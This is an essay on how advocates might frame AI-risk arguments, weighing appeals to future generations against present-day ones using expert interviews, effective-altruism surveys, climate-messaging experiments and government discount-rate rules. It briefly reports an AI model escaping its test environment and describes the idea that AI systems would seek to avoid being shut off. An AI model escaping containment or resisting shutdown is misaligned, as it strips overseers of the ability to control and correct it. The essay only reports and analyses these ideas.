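Raters could see the authors' names, which may have mattered a great deal. A commenter suspected that researchers call an argument "speculative" when it comes from a stranger and insightful when it comes from someone they respect, and suggested testing this by swapping the names. The exact order is also unreliable, because there were so few raters that the gap between Steinhardt's average for liking (5.7) and Gates's (5.4) could easily be due to chance.

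### What researchers object to

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to major conferences. The interviews covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have reasons to avoid being shut off. Researchers were split on both. Sceptics often said that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, catch them in testing, or choose objectives that avoided them. About a fifth thought that humanity would never build such advanced AI, a position that has since become much harder to hold.

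Few of these objections concern whose lives are at stake. A researcher who expects testing to catch the problem has no more reason to fear for their own family than for people in the distant future. Persuading that researcher requires an argument about why testing might fail, which neither framing provides.

Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are large effects for one conversation, but they were self-reported and there was no comparison group. Of the 55 who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to know more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. A well-defined problem that suits their skills may matter more to them than a better description of the stakes.

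A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did assign readings at random. It recruited 111 experts, mostly academics, about a tenth of those emailed. Each read one of four passages: Russell's warning about misaligned AI, an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of technology, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance.

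Arguments may still move experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so a comparison of their final answers alone can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on Field's five-point scale. The passages also didn't test the long-future framing.

Before reading anything, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. An expert can easily agree in principle that researchers should be concerned and still think that advocates exaggerate, and a blunter warning might only confirm that impression.

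Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation may exist because the sample included safety researchers, who learn these terms because they are already worried.

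If Field is right, researchers should be easier to persuade now than in 2022. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that safety research now appears regularly at major conferences, so more researchers probably encounter these ideas through their own work.

### Do effective altruists accept longtermism?

People choosing a career are a different audience, because many who enter AI safety come through effective altruism. If longtermism is what persuades them, it should have strong support within the movement.

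In 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and 35% disagreed. Only about 25% thought those causes should be the movement's primary focus, and 45% disagreed. Respondents had expected other effective altruists to be much keener on longtermist causes. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, though most considered that work at least somewhat promising. AE Studio described these views as lukewarm, a result it hadn't hoped for.

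Rethink Priorities objected that its surveys, which had much larger samples, had found something different. AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities among more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and more than 800 who worked directly on the movement's causes. Less involved members gave more weight to global poverty. More people agreed than disagreed that effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good", a view close to strong longtermism. The answers formed two camps, so Rethink Priorities called the movement divided rather than lukewarm.

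It also questioned AE Studio's wording. "Promising" can suggest that a cause is new and undeveloped. Someone can personally put AI first without wanting it to be everyone's "primary focus", or can support longtermism but think leaders handled the shift badly. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different people different questions, and that its respondents were highly involved too.

Rethink Priorities' survey is better evidence of what committed members want to fund, because it asked about resources and had many more respondents. AE Studio itself gave that survey's results more weight as a guide to priorities. But neither survey shows how many people work on AI *because of* longtermism. Nanda, who wasn't really a longtermist, would have counted as a supporter of a "longtermist cause" in both. AE Studio's companion survey of about 125 alignment researchers doesn't show this either,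 since it covered matters such as research directions and when advanced AI would arrive.

More and less involved members may differ because people come to accept longtermism as they spend time in the movement, in which case the longtermist pitch works slowly. Or those who don't accept it may lose interest and leave, which would mean the pitch drives people away.

### What people say drew them in

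Surveys of people in the field have mostly recorded where they came across the ideas rather than which argument convinced them. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the newest members most often first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew (17%), from 80,000 Hours (17%) or on a podcast (15%).

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a more detailed survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. Most of the 217 respondents were doing or considering longtermist work. Their median age when they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas was 20. From their life stories, Rose found that for 36% this first encounter involved a friend, relative or other personal contact. Rose also asked each person for the four factors since their teens that had most increased the good they expected to do. The 867 answers ranged from particular conversations to a generally altruistic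 outlook, and only about 38% were specific people, organisations, pieces of writing or discussion groups.

The funder asked a similar question in 2023, and Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results for 329 people. A quarter named a university group among their four main influences, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Among writers, Yudkowsky had the most mentions (37), followed by MacAskill (17), the philosopher Peter Singer (14), and Bostrom and Toby Ord (12 each).

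The three writers associated with the long future received 41 mentions and Yudkowsky, who warns that everyone will die, received 37, but a reader could have taken either framing, or neither, from these writers. In the 2020 survey, the work of MacAskill's that introduced the most people was *Doing Good Better*, a book about choosing charities and careers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is mostly about how AI could escape control.

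The individual stories in Asya's article are more informative, though they are few and Asya picked people who were already doing valuable work. Marius, who founded the safety organisation Apollo, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Gabe got Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, as a new student at Harvard, and joined a group that discussed such risks over dinner. Adam had long believed superintelligent AI would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. As language models improved, he became convinced the problem was urgent, and he made most of his close friends in a student reading group on AI safety. Adam changed his mind about how soon the danger would come, which fits the present-generation framing better than the long-future one. Making friends and having a next step to take probably mattered as well.

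More direct evidence comes from a survey of 70 people about the arguments that had converted them, but the results aren't public. A commenter under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentioned the survey and offered to share the results privately.

### The people who never joined

Even a complete record of what persuaded people would leave out those who heard the same arguments and weren't persuaded. Rose admits that the 2020 survey is "primarily data about success stories". Respondents did report more bad experiences with groups linked to the rationality community than with others, but the survey didn't include anyone whom the ideas had put off completely.

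Surveys of people who already work in AI safety can be misleading about which pitch works better. Suppose recruiters give the long-future pitch to 900 students and the present-generation pitch to 100, and that 2% of the first group and 5% of the second go into AI safety. A survey of these 23 recruits would find that 18 of them, or 78%, had come through the long-future pitch, although the other pitch was two and a half times as effective per student. The survey also wouldn't show whether the other 882 students who heard the long-future pitch were indifferent to it or were now unwilling to listen to effective altruists at all.

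Zabel's evidence that many useful recruits had come through effective altruism has the same weakness. The safety researchers in *How to become an AI safety researcher* all knew something about effective altruism or the rationality community, and most were active in one of them. That could mean these communities are unusually good at persuading people, or that for years people had hardly any other way to hear about the field.

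Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had a further bias because it mainly invited people whom its staff and advisers already expected to do valuable longtermist work. Rose suggests that respondents may also remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they really were. A committed longtermist might sincerely recall being moved by concern for future generations at 19, when they were actually moved by fear or a persuasive friend.

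To avoid these problems, recruiters would have to randomly assign each student one of the invitations, then count how many apply and how many are still in the field a few years later. If 2% apply after one invitation and 3% after the other, they would need about 3,800 students per invitation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to ask people who didn't apply what they now think of AI safety, or they would again miss anyone the invitation had put off.

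Insiders are more believable when they criticise the approach that recruited them. Justen, Base and Li surveyed 19 AI safety experts in 2023, and a majority agreed that most organisations with effective altruism branding that want to help with AI safety should drop the branding. Most also thought that contact with effective altruism generally improved people's safety work, so they weren't simply hostile to the movement. But 35 of the 54 people invited didn't reply. The survey also took place less than a year after FTX collapsed, so the experts' advice may have had more to do with effective altruism's reputation than with anything about future generations.

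## What does climate communication show about appeals to future generations?

Climate researchers have run large experiments on appeals to the future, whereas AI safety recruiters haven't yet randomly assigned pitches to students and counted who joins the field. Four of the climate experiments had nearly 100,000 participants in total. Thinking about the people who will come after us usually strengthened participants' beliefs, their support for policies or their stated plans, but it had less effect on actions that took effort. Most of these appeals concerned children the participants already knew, so the results are better evidence about the next-generation framing than about the long-future framing.

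### Asking people how they want to be remembered

People discount climate damage that is years away. State of the Planet, a Columbia University website, links this tendency to our preference for spending money now over saving it for retirement. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) tried to overcome it by appealing to people's wish to leave a good legacy. Grist's *Is legacy the key to climate action?* contrasts this approach with the more common ones of telling people that climate action will improve their own lives and asking them to think of the children.

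In a pilot with 245 Americans, the quarter who cared most about their legacy promised an environmental charity an average of $3.41 of a $10 prize they might win, compared with $1.75 for the quarter who cared least. Generous people may score higher on both measures, so Zaval and colleagues ran an experiment with 312 other people. One group wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, and the other went straight to the questions.

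| Measure | No essay | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and responsibility for it (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| Intention to act over the next month (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 |
| Average donation from a $10 prize | $2.31 | $3.34 |
| Share who donated anything | 61% | 70% |

The donations are weaker evidence than they look because participants were giving away money they would probably never receive. If one of the 312 won the prize, as in the pilot, promising an extra dollar cost about a third of a cent on average. The other group wrote nothing, so any essay about being a good person might have had the same effect. The instructions also didn't ask anyone to imagine the distant future. They suggested, among other things, thinking about skills or knowledge to teach others, which most people would pass on to someone they know.

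### Protecting the next generation

The Potential Energy Coalition, which tests climate messages, compared many reasons for supporting climate policies in *Later is Too Late* (2024), the online version of its 2023 report. Hadwen's *Review of Later is Too Late report* (2023) describes the research as an online survey of adults in 23 countries, which the coalition designed and analysed with Yale University's climate communication programme and other partners.

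According to National Observer's *One meme rule them all* (2024), protecting the planet for the next generation was the main reason for action in every country. It was 12 times more popular than creating jobs and had almost double the impact of "making polluters pay". The coalition's head sums up the winning message as love for the next generation.

The ratio of 12 depends heavily on how few people chose jobs. It would be the same if, for example, 36% had picked the next generation and 3% had picked jobs. The winning reason also mentions protecting the planet, so some of its popularity may have nothing to do with future people.

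The jobs argument did badly here but came first in the Seismic Foundation's test of warnings about AI. New jobs are a side benefit of climate policy, while lost jobs are one of the harms people fear from AI, which helps explain the difference. Advocates therefore can't assume that an argument will rank the same on both issues.

Advice from climate campaigners gives some reason to avoid the long-future framing. CleanTechnica's *Fixing Climate Communications* (2026) describes a report that drew on six years of message tests and concluded that climate messages had become too complex, conceptual, extreme, global and ideological. Rethink Priorities suspected that longtermism sounded abstract and ideological to the public, and an appeal on behalf of all humanity is also very global. Warnings that everyone will die could easily seem too extreme.

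### A letter to a child

The largest experiment is by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, who tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Three of the exercises are especially relevant to AI:

- **A letter to the future.** Participants thought of a child under five and wrote a letter for the child to find around 2055, as a 30-year-old with a family. They described what they had done and still wanted to do to leave a habitable planet, and how they hoped to be remembered.
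- **A threat close to home.** Participants read about recent disasters in their own region, such as Hurricane Harvey for Americans. They then wrote about how climate change would affect them, their family and friends, and their community, as if it were happening today.
- **Doom and gloom.** Participants read alarming facts about the effects of climate change.

The letter uses the next-generation framing. The exercise about local disasters is the closest of the three to the present-generation framing, although it didn't include a warning that everyone could die.

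In Vlasceanu and colleagues' study, different exercises worked best for different outcomes. The exercise about a threat close to home raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. The gloomy facts increased the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, but reduced support for climate policies among people who weren't already fairly convinced that climate change was a serious problem.

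None of the exercises increased effort. Participants could plant up to eight real trees, one for each page of numbers they searched for particular combinations, and all three of these exercises seemed to reduce the number they planted. One likely reason is that the exercises took time, which left people with less patience for the search. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, several other exercises appeared to increase tree planting, but the letter still didn't. Thinking about such an enormous problem may also have made planting a few trees seem pointless.

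The letter's main advantage was that it worked on many kinds of people, increasing policy support at almost every level of prior belief in climate change. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed 51,224 of the responses and found that the letter raised belief and policy support across the political spectrum. Conservatives in the control group planted about as many trees as liberals, despite believing less in climate change, but no exercise clearly led conservatives to plant more.

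Two later experiments in the United States included versions of the same letter. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) asked people to write to a child or teenager they knew, who would read the letter in 2050. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) used the letter as a benchmark for 16 new exercises because it had done so well before.

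| Experiment | Participants | What the letter achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 people in 63 countries | The largest rise in policy support | People planted fewer trees |
| Sinclair and colleagues | 7,624 Americans who believed in climate change | Stronger intentions to act and to share information, and more faith that action helps | The main measures didn't include actual behaviour |
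| Goldwert and colleagues | 31,324 Americans | Among Democrats, the largest rise in financial support for the cause | Its effect on efforts to raise public awareness could be due to chance |

The experiment by Goldwert and colleagues is the most useful for campaigners because some participants actually donated money or wrote to their representative. In the most effective exercise overall, participants learned that marches, donations and letters to officials can work, and that taking part can make them happier and bring them friends. This exercise increased efforts to raise public awareness by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure increased donations the most, and it also increased financial support among Republicans.

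A patriotic appeal to protect the American way of life was the most effective message at getting people to write to their representative. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise the share who wrote from 41% in the control group to about 47%. Other messages, including ones about the country people live in now, can therefore rival appeals to future generations.

The letter also had the highest dropout rate. Goldwert and Vlasceanu report in the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* that 1,733 people began the survey in the letter group and 1,194 finished the exercise, a loss of 31% compared with about 20% in the control group. Those who stayed may have cared more about the climate or about children, which would make the letter look more effective than it was. Real audiences can leave even more easily than paid participants.

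Campaigners also can't make voters spend three minutes writing a letter to a child. Someone who writes one has to list their own good deeds and promises, and may then want to live up to them. Reading a slogan about grandchildren involves none of this, so a slogan could have a much weaker effect.

These experiments also show little about whether the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted people again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to detect a lasting change. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* gives some reason for optimism about repeated messages. People who received moral arguments through an app took civic or political action at a 34% higher rate than the control group, though looking up information or talking to a friend counted as action. They recorded at least one action on about 18 of the 56 days,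 compared with 16 in the control group. The result supports moral appeals in general, but it can't show whether appeals to future generations work better than others.

### Does a threat have to feel close?

Many of these exercises rest on the psychological distance hypothesis, which holds that people see climate change as an uncertain problem that will affect distant places and people unlike themselves, far in the future. Making it feel closer in any of these ways should make them more concerned and more willing to act. If the hypothesis is right, appeals to humanity's long future are at a serious disadvantage.

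The evidence is mixed on whether feeling closer to climate change goes with greater concern and more support for climate policies. Sinclair and colleagues cite studies that found this link and others with inconsistent results. In their own experiment, imagining the future made people more willing to act but did not make climate change feel any closer. The letter increased anger, hope and determination instead. The exercise about local disasters in the 63-country study also casts some doubt on the importance of closeness, since it strengthened belief but not effort.

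Research on health messages also suggests that making a threat more personal isn't enough to change what people intend to do. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, covers six studies of people's intentions to live more sustainably. None found that stressing health worked better than stressing the environment or national security, or than giving no message. Randomised trials generally found no difference in intentions to campaign either.

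But it may matter who the victim is. Sinclair and colleagues asked one group to imagine themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and another to imagine a fictional character in the same future. The two versions differ mainly in who suffers, so the study is close to the experiment that researchers have not yet run on AI.

Intentions to act increased most among participants who imagined themselves in the near future, closely followed by those who wrote to a child. Imagining the fictional character also increased intentions, but less. This order fits the idea that people care most about themselves and their families, though the ranking alone doesn't show that the differences are larger than chance. The fictional character was a stranger in the same near future, so the result doesn't show how people would react to victims centuries from now.

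Other groups imagined a good future that climate action had made possible, and their intentions didn't clearly rise. This counts somewhat against Geoffrey Miller's hunch that hope would motivate people who already accept the danger, since everyone in the study believed in climate change. But Miller was mainly worried about burnout over years of work, which an exercise lasting a few minutes can't test.

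### Children, not people centuries away

The successful appeals all focus on the next lifetime or so. The letters arrive in 2050 or 2055, and the Potential Energy Coalition's winning message is about the next generation. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), Vlasceanu advises talking to undecided people about local disasters, collective action, and the effects on their children "in just a couple of decades".

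The child in the letter is also already alive, so the letter doesn't rely on the moral premise that makes longtermism controversial, and its success isn't evidence that people accept that premise. The letter is more like the messages about children and grandchildren that did well in Rethink Priorities' early tests.

None of these experiments tested an appeal on behalf of people in 2300 or 3000, so they don't show that such an appeal would fail. To find out, researchers could ask one group to write a letter to a child they know and another to write one to a stranger who will find it in 500 years. If both letters increased policy support equally, advocates would have much less reason to avoid appeals to the distant future.

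### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate campaigners can usually assume their audience believes in climate change. In the 63-country study, average belief in it was about 86 out of 100, and Sinclair and colleagues left out people who denied it. A letter to a child gives people a reason to care about a danger they already accept, but it doesn't help convince someone who thinks AI is harmless.

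Climate campaigners can also point to past floods and fires, including local ones, as examples of the harm they predict. Advocates worried about AI have no earlier catastrophe to point to, only smaller incidents such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. An escaped model that people bring back under control is only a warning sign, so audiences have to accept a further argument about what more capable systems would do.

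The remedies for climate change and AI risk also differ. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* calls the solutions to climate change "clear" and lists phasing out fossil fuels, regulating polluting industries and changing what people consume. Someone writing to a child about the climate can mention flying less or eating less beef, while someone writing about AI could list little beyond contacting a legislator or joining a campaign.

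That could weaken the appeal considerably. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about a legacy changes behaviour only when people feel some control over the outcome. The most successful exercise in Goldwert and colleagues' study may be easier to adapt, because it was about what people can achieve together. Advocates of the testing law could describe campaigns that won new safety rules for other industries, then explain how to join a similar campaign for AI.

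The most important difference between climate change and AI is probably the timing of the harm. Climate damage builds up over decades, so a 60-year-old can expect to escape the worst of it while a grandchild can't. Mentioning the grandchild adds a victim who has more to lose. If AI kills everyone within ten years, as Hubinger fears it might, the grandparent and the grandchild both die. Mentioning the grandchild then gives the listener another person to protect without moving the danger further into the future.

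The letter exercise would also need rewriting, since it depends on the child being alive in 2055 to read the letter. Appeals to legacy have the same problem, because extinction would leave nobody to remember anyone. Advocates could make that loss part of the warning, but they couldn't tell from Zaval and colleagues' results whether it works. The participants imagined being remembered fondly, which is a much more pleasant thought than being forgotten.

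### An AI counterpart to Climate Outreach

Climate campaigners also have organisations that AI safety lacks. Climate Outreach, a British charity, divides the public into seven groups according to their values rather than their age or income. Its original survey covered 10,385 people. It studies what motivates each group and whom they trust, publishes the results as a free toolkit, and trains people to use it. Users range from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, partly because the charity stays out of party politics.

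In 2026 a communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work proposed an equivalent for AI. After reviewing lists of several hundred AI organisations, the specialist concluded that all the parts of such a service existed somewhere but nobody had put them together. The biggest gap was in training doctors, scientists, religious leaders and other trusted people to talk to sceptical adults who weren't looking for information about AI.

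Engagious's focus groups support that concern, since warnings from the heads of AI companies did little to convince conservatives. A doctor or a pastor might do better, although neither has any special knowledge of whether AI could escape human control. An organisation that trained them would have to make sure they could answer questions honestly without pretending to be experts.

The plan is fairly cheap. The specialist first considered a large new survey, then suggested building on an existing survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The new organisation would sort people into the seven existing groups, find out whom each group trusts on AI, and test messages on them. This depends on the institutes' cooperation, which the specialist had not yet requested.

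The specialist presents Climate Outreach as proof that the idea can work because many organisations use its materials, but that doesn't show how much the materials have changed public opinion. The proposal's predicted effects are only modest, from a few percentage points to the low double digits in the groups it targets. It also includes a prediction, based partly on the Seismic Foundation's study, that warnings about present harms will work better than existing AI safety messages in most groups.

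One reader asked whether a lack of public engagement is what holds AI safety back, and suggested helping policy experts and professional groups first. The specialist replied that governments respond to issues voters rank highly and may have little time left to act, but agreed to start by asking whether those narrower audiences need the service more. The reader also warned that an AI organisation might need a different audience than Climate Outreach does, and a different way of earning trust.

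Grouping people by their values could still help settle part of the argument over framing. A test that averages everyone's reactions could miss a message that works well on the quarter or so of people with longtermist beliefs and poorly on everyone else. If those people are concentrated in one or two of the value groups, advocates could use the long-future framing with those groups and talk to the rest about people alive today.

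## How do cost-benefit rules and discount rates treat future lives?

When an agency writes detailed rules under something like the testing law, it usually has to follow its government's guidance on comparing the rules' costs and benefits. That guidance suits the present-generation framing much better than the long-future framing. Agencies give nearly full weight to deaths prevented soon, give less weight to deaths prevented later, and leave out people who would never be born. A civil servant may therefore care a great deal about later generations but have no way to count them.

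### How agencies put a price on safety

An American agency starts by multiplying the number of deaths it expects a policy to prevent by the value of a statistical life. Despite its name, this figure is based on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, not on the worth of any particular person. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is the total they would pay, $13 million.

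Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, describe two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask them, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

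If the benefit arrives later, the agency converts it to a present value:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

The present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years is B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Suppose a rule costs $500 million today and will prevent 100 deaths 20 years from now. If each prevented death is valued at $13 million, the benefit is $1.3 billion. Its present value is about $720 million at a discount rate of 3% and $336 million at 7%, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test only at the lower rate.

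The choice of discount rate matters far more over a century. At 2%, saving one life today counts as much as saving about 7 lives 100 years from now. That number rises to about 19 at 3% and 868 at 7%. At 7%, preventing a death in 2126 would be worth about $15,000 to an agency today.

Bostrom's enormous numbers therefore have little effect on the result. If a policy saved the same number of lives every year forever, the first 100 years would make up about 95% of its value at a 3% discount rate.

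Even without discounting, an official would struggle to count the loss of humanity's future. Someone who might have lived in 2300 can't pay for safety today. An agency that counts deaths prevented would include everyone AI might kill in 2036, but not the later generations who would then never be born. Climate rules avoid much of this problem because they mostly protect future people who will exist anyway.

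Discounting reduces the value of protecting people alive today much less than the value of protecting people in the distant future. A benefit ten years away keeps 74% of its value at a 3% annual discount rate and 51% at 7%.

### Do the reasons for discounting apply to lives?

Governments discount for several reasons, and some are much better reasons for discounting money than lives. The British Treasury commissioned two economists to review its rate, and Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, break the old one into its parts:

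r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

**Growth** accounts for the largest part of the discount rate, μg. Here g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If people in 2126 are several times richer than we are, an extra £100 will do less for them than for us.

That argument doesn't carry over easily to lives. Being rich doesn't make someone's death matter less, and richer people usually pay more to stay safe. The Treasury used to leave growth out when it discounted health, which gave a rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom recommend applying the standard rate to everything and raising the money value of health over time, perhaps by about 2% a year, which gives almost the same result. If an agency did this for lives and used a 3% discount rate, one life today would count as much as about 2.7 lives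 a century from now, compared with 19 if the value stayed fixed.

**Opportunity cost** is what the government gives up by spending money now. At a 3% return, £1 invested today would grow to about £19 in a century and might then save more people. This is a reason to compare a safety measure with other investments, but it doesn't show that later deaths matter less. Investing the money instead also wouldn't help if humanity went extinct, because nobody would be left to spend it.

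**The chance of not existing** is part of L. If something has a 1% chance each year of wiping out the people a policy is meant to help, a benefit 100 years away has about a 37% chance of reaching them. Few people would object to allowing for this risk. But if the policy is meant to reduce the same risk, an official who uses a fixed 1% is assuming that the policy won't reduce it.

The old L also covered the chance that a project would become obsolete, and nobody had specified how much of the 1% was for each purpose. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% but justify it as an allowance for the fact that most public projects bring their largest benefits when society is already doing well.

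**Pure time preference** (δ) means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. It is the most disputed of these reasons when the benefit is a life, because it makes a death in 2126 matter less than an identical death today. On its own, a rate of 0.5% would make one life today count as much as 147 lives 1,000 years from now. Freeman and Groom note that some theories of welfare set δ to zero. They kept it at 0.5%, partly because there is little good evidence on what society prefers, and recommended discussing fairness between generations separately.

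People may not always want their own health sooner. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes points out that nobody can save or trade health like money, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age. Cropper and colleagues found that the public prefers saving lives sooner, but that doesn't settle the question either, since many respondents had practical reasons for this preference.

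An official can reasonably discount a policy's monetary costs without believing that distant deaths matter less. The rules in force determine whether the official may use a lower rate for lives.

### Which rates are in force?

In the United States, discount rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. According to PolicyRisk, it covers any federal rule with an economic impact of $100 million or more a year. Congress could pass the testing law without a cost-benefit analysis, but an agency writing expensive rules under it would probably need one.

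The 2003 version of Circular A-4 directed agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate came from the return on government debt, and the higher one from the return on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with a default of 2%, slightly above the 1.7% in its draft, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the new version also explained when agencies could count effects on the rest of the world.

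Supporters presented the change as a gain for later generations. A director at the Environmental Defense Fund said it would "put appropriate emphasis on impacts to future generations" (Environmental Defense Fund's *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards*). But Bergeson and Hutton describe the budget office's method as almost identical to its 2003 one, with newer numbers, so the lower rate mostly reflected lower returns on government debt.

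The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, objected to the method itself. Its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* called the choice of discount rate ethical rather than objective, and said that drawing a number out of a hat would be equally defensible. This is a fair criticism of using bond returns to measure what we owe people in 2126, but it applies equally to a higher rate.

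The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The present value of a benefit 100 years away is 62% lower at the reinstated 3% rate than at the revision's 2% rate, and more than 99% lower at the reinstated 7% rate.

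The 2003 version makes some allowance for later generations. If a rule has important effects on them, the agency can supplement its main results with a calculation that uses a lower discount rate, as long as that rate is above zero.

Britain has moved in the other direction. The Treasury last updated HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the government's guide to judging spending and policy, on 28 October 2026 to change the approach to discounting, and the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%. Complaints that the old rate "unfairly undermines" long-term projects had led to a review of the rate, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The Treasury said it wanted a "fairer hearing" for transport, housing and social infrastructure, Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and preventing human extinction was not a reason for the cut.

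British discount rates are also lower for more distant years, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A pound in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than 1p at 5%, or about 19p on average. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same result, well below the 3% midway between the two. The further away the benefit, the more of the average comes from the low rate, so the equivalent single rate falls.

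HM Treasury had used discount rates of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom proposed lower rates, and still lower ones for "social insurance" projects that protect society from severe disasters.

| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Benefit in 100 years worth 1 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 20 |
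| Proposed for standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 13 |
| Proposed for social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 3 |

The social insurance rate is lower because help is worth most when society is in trouble. Freeman and Groom give the examples of preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. They don't mention AI, but there would be a good case for applying the same rate to AI tests that prevented a national disaster. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

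From 2018 the Treasury also limited these calculations to 125 years, which left out nearly all of the future that longtermists care about. Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse effects on people's welfare directly over such long periods, because small errors in the discount rate compound into huge ones. For projects that affect several generations, they also want officials to show the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss what is fair. This would let official papers include long-future arguments without assigning them a monetary value.

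### How much is it worth to protect people alive today?

Shulman and Thornley argue that advocates don't need to win the argument about future people, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophes than governments do now. For example, about 340 million people live in the United States, so a policy that lowers the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points prevents 340,000 deaths in expectation. At $13 million per death prevented, that is worth about $4.4 trillion before discounting, even though this leaves out everyone abroad, about 96% of the people alive today.

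Their own estimate is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 10% for one from AI. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk stays constant. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population below 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

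They then consider a package of measures, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points (5/9 of 0.1, rounded down).
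2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the present value is $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

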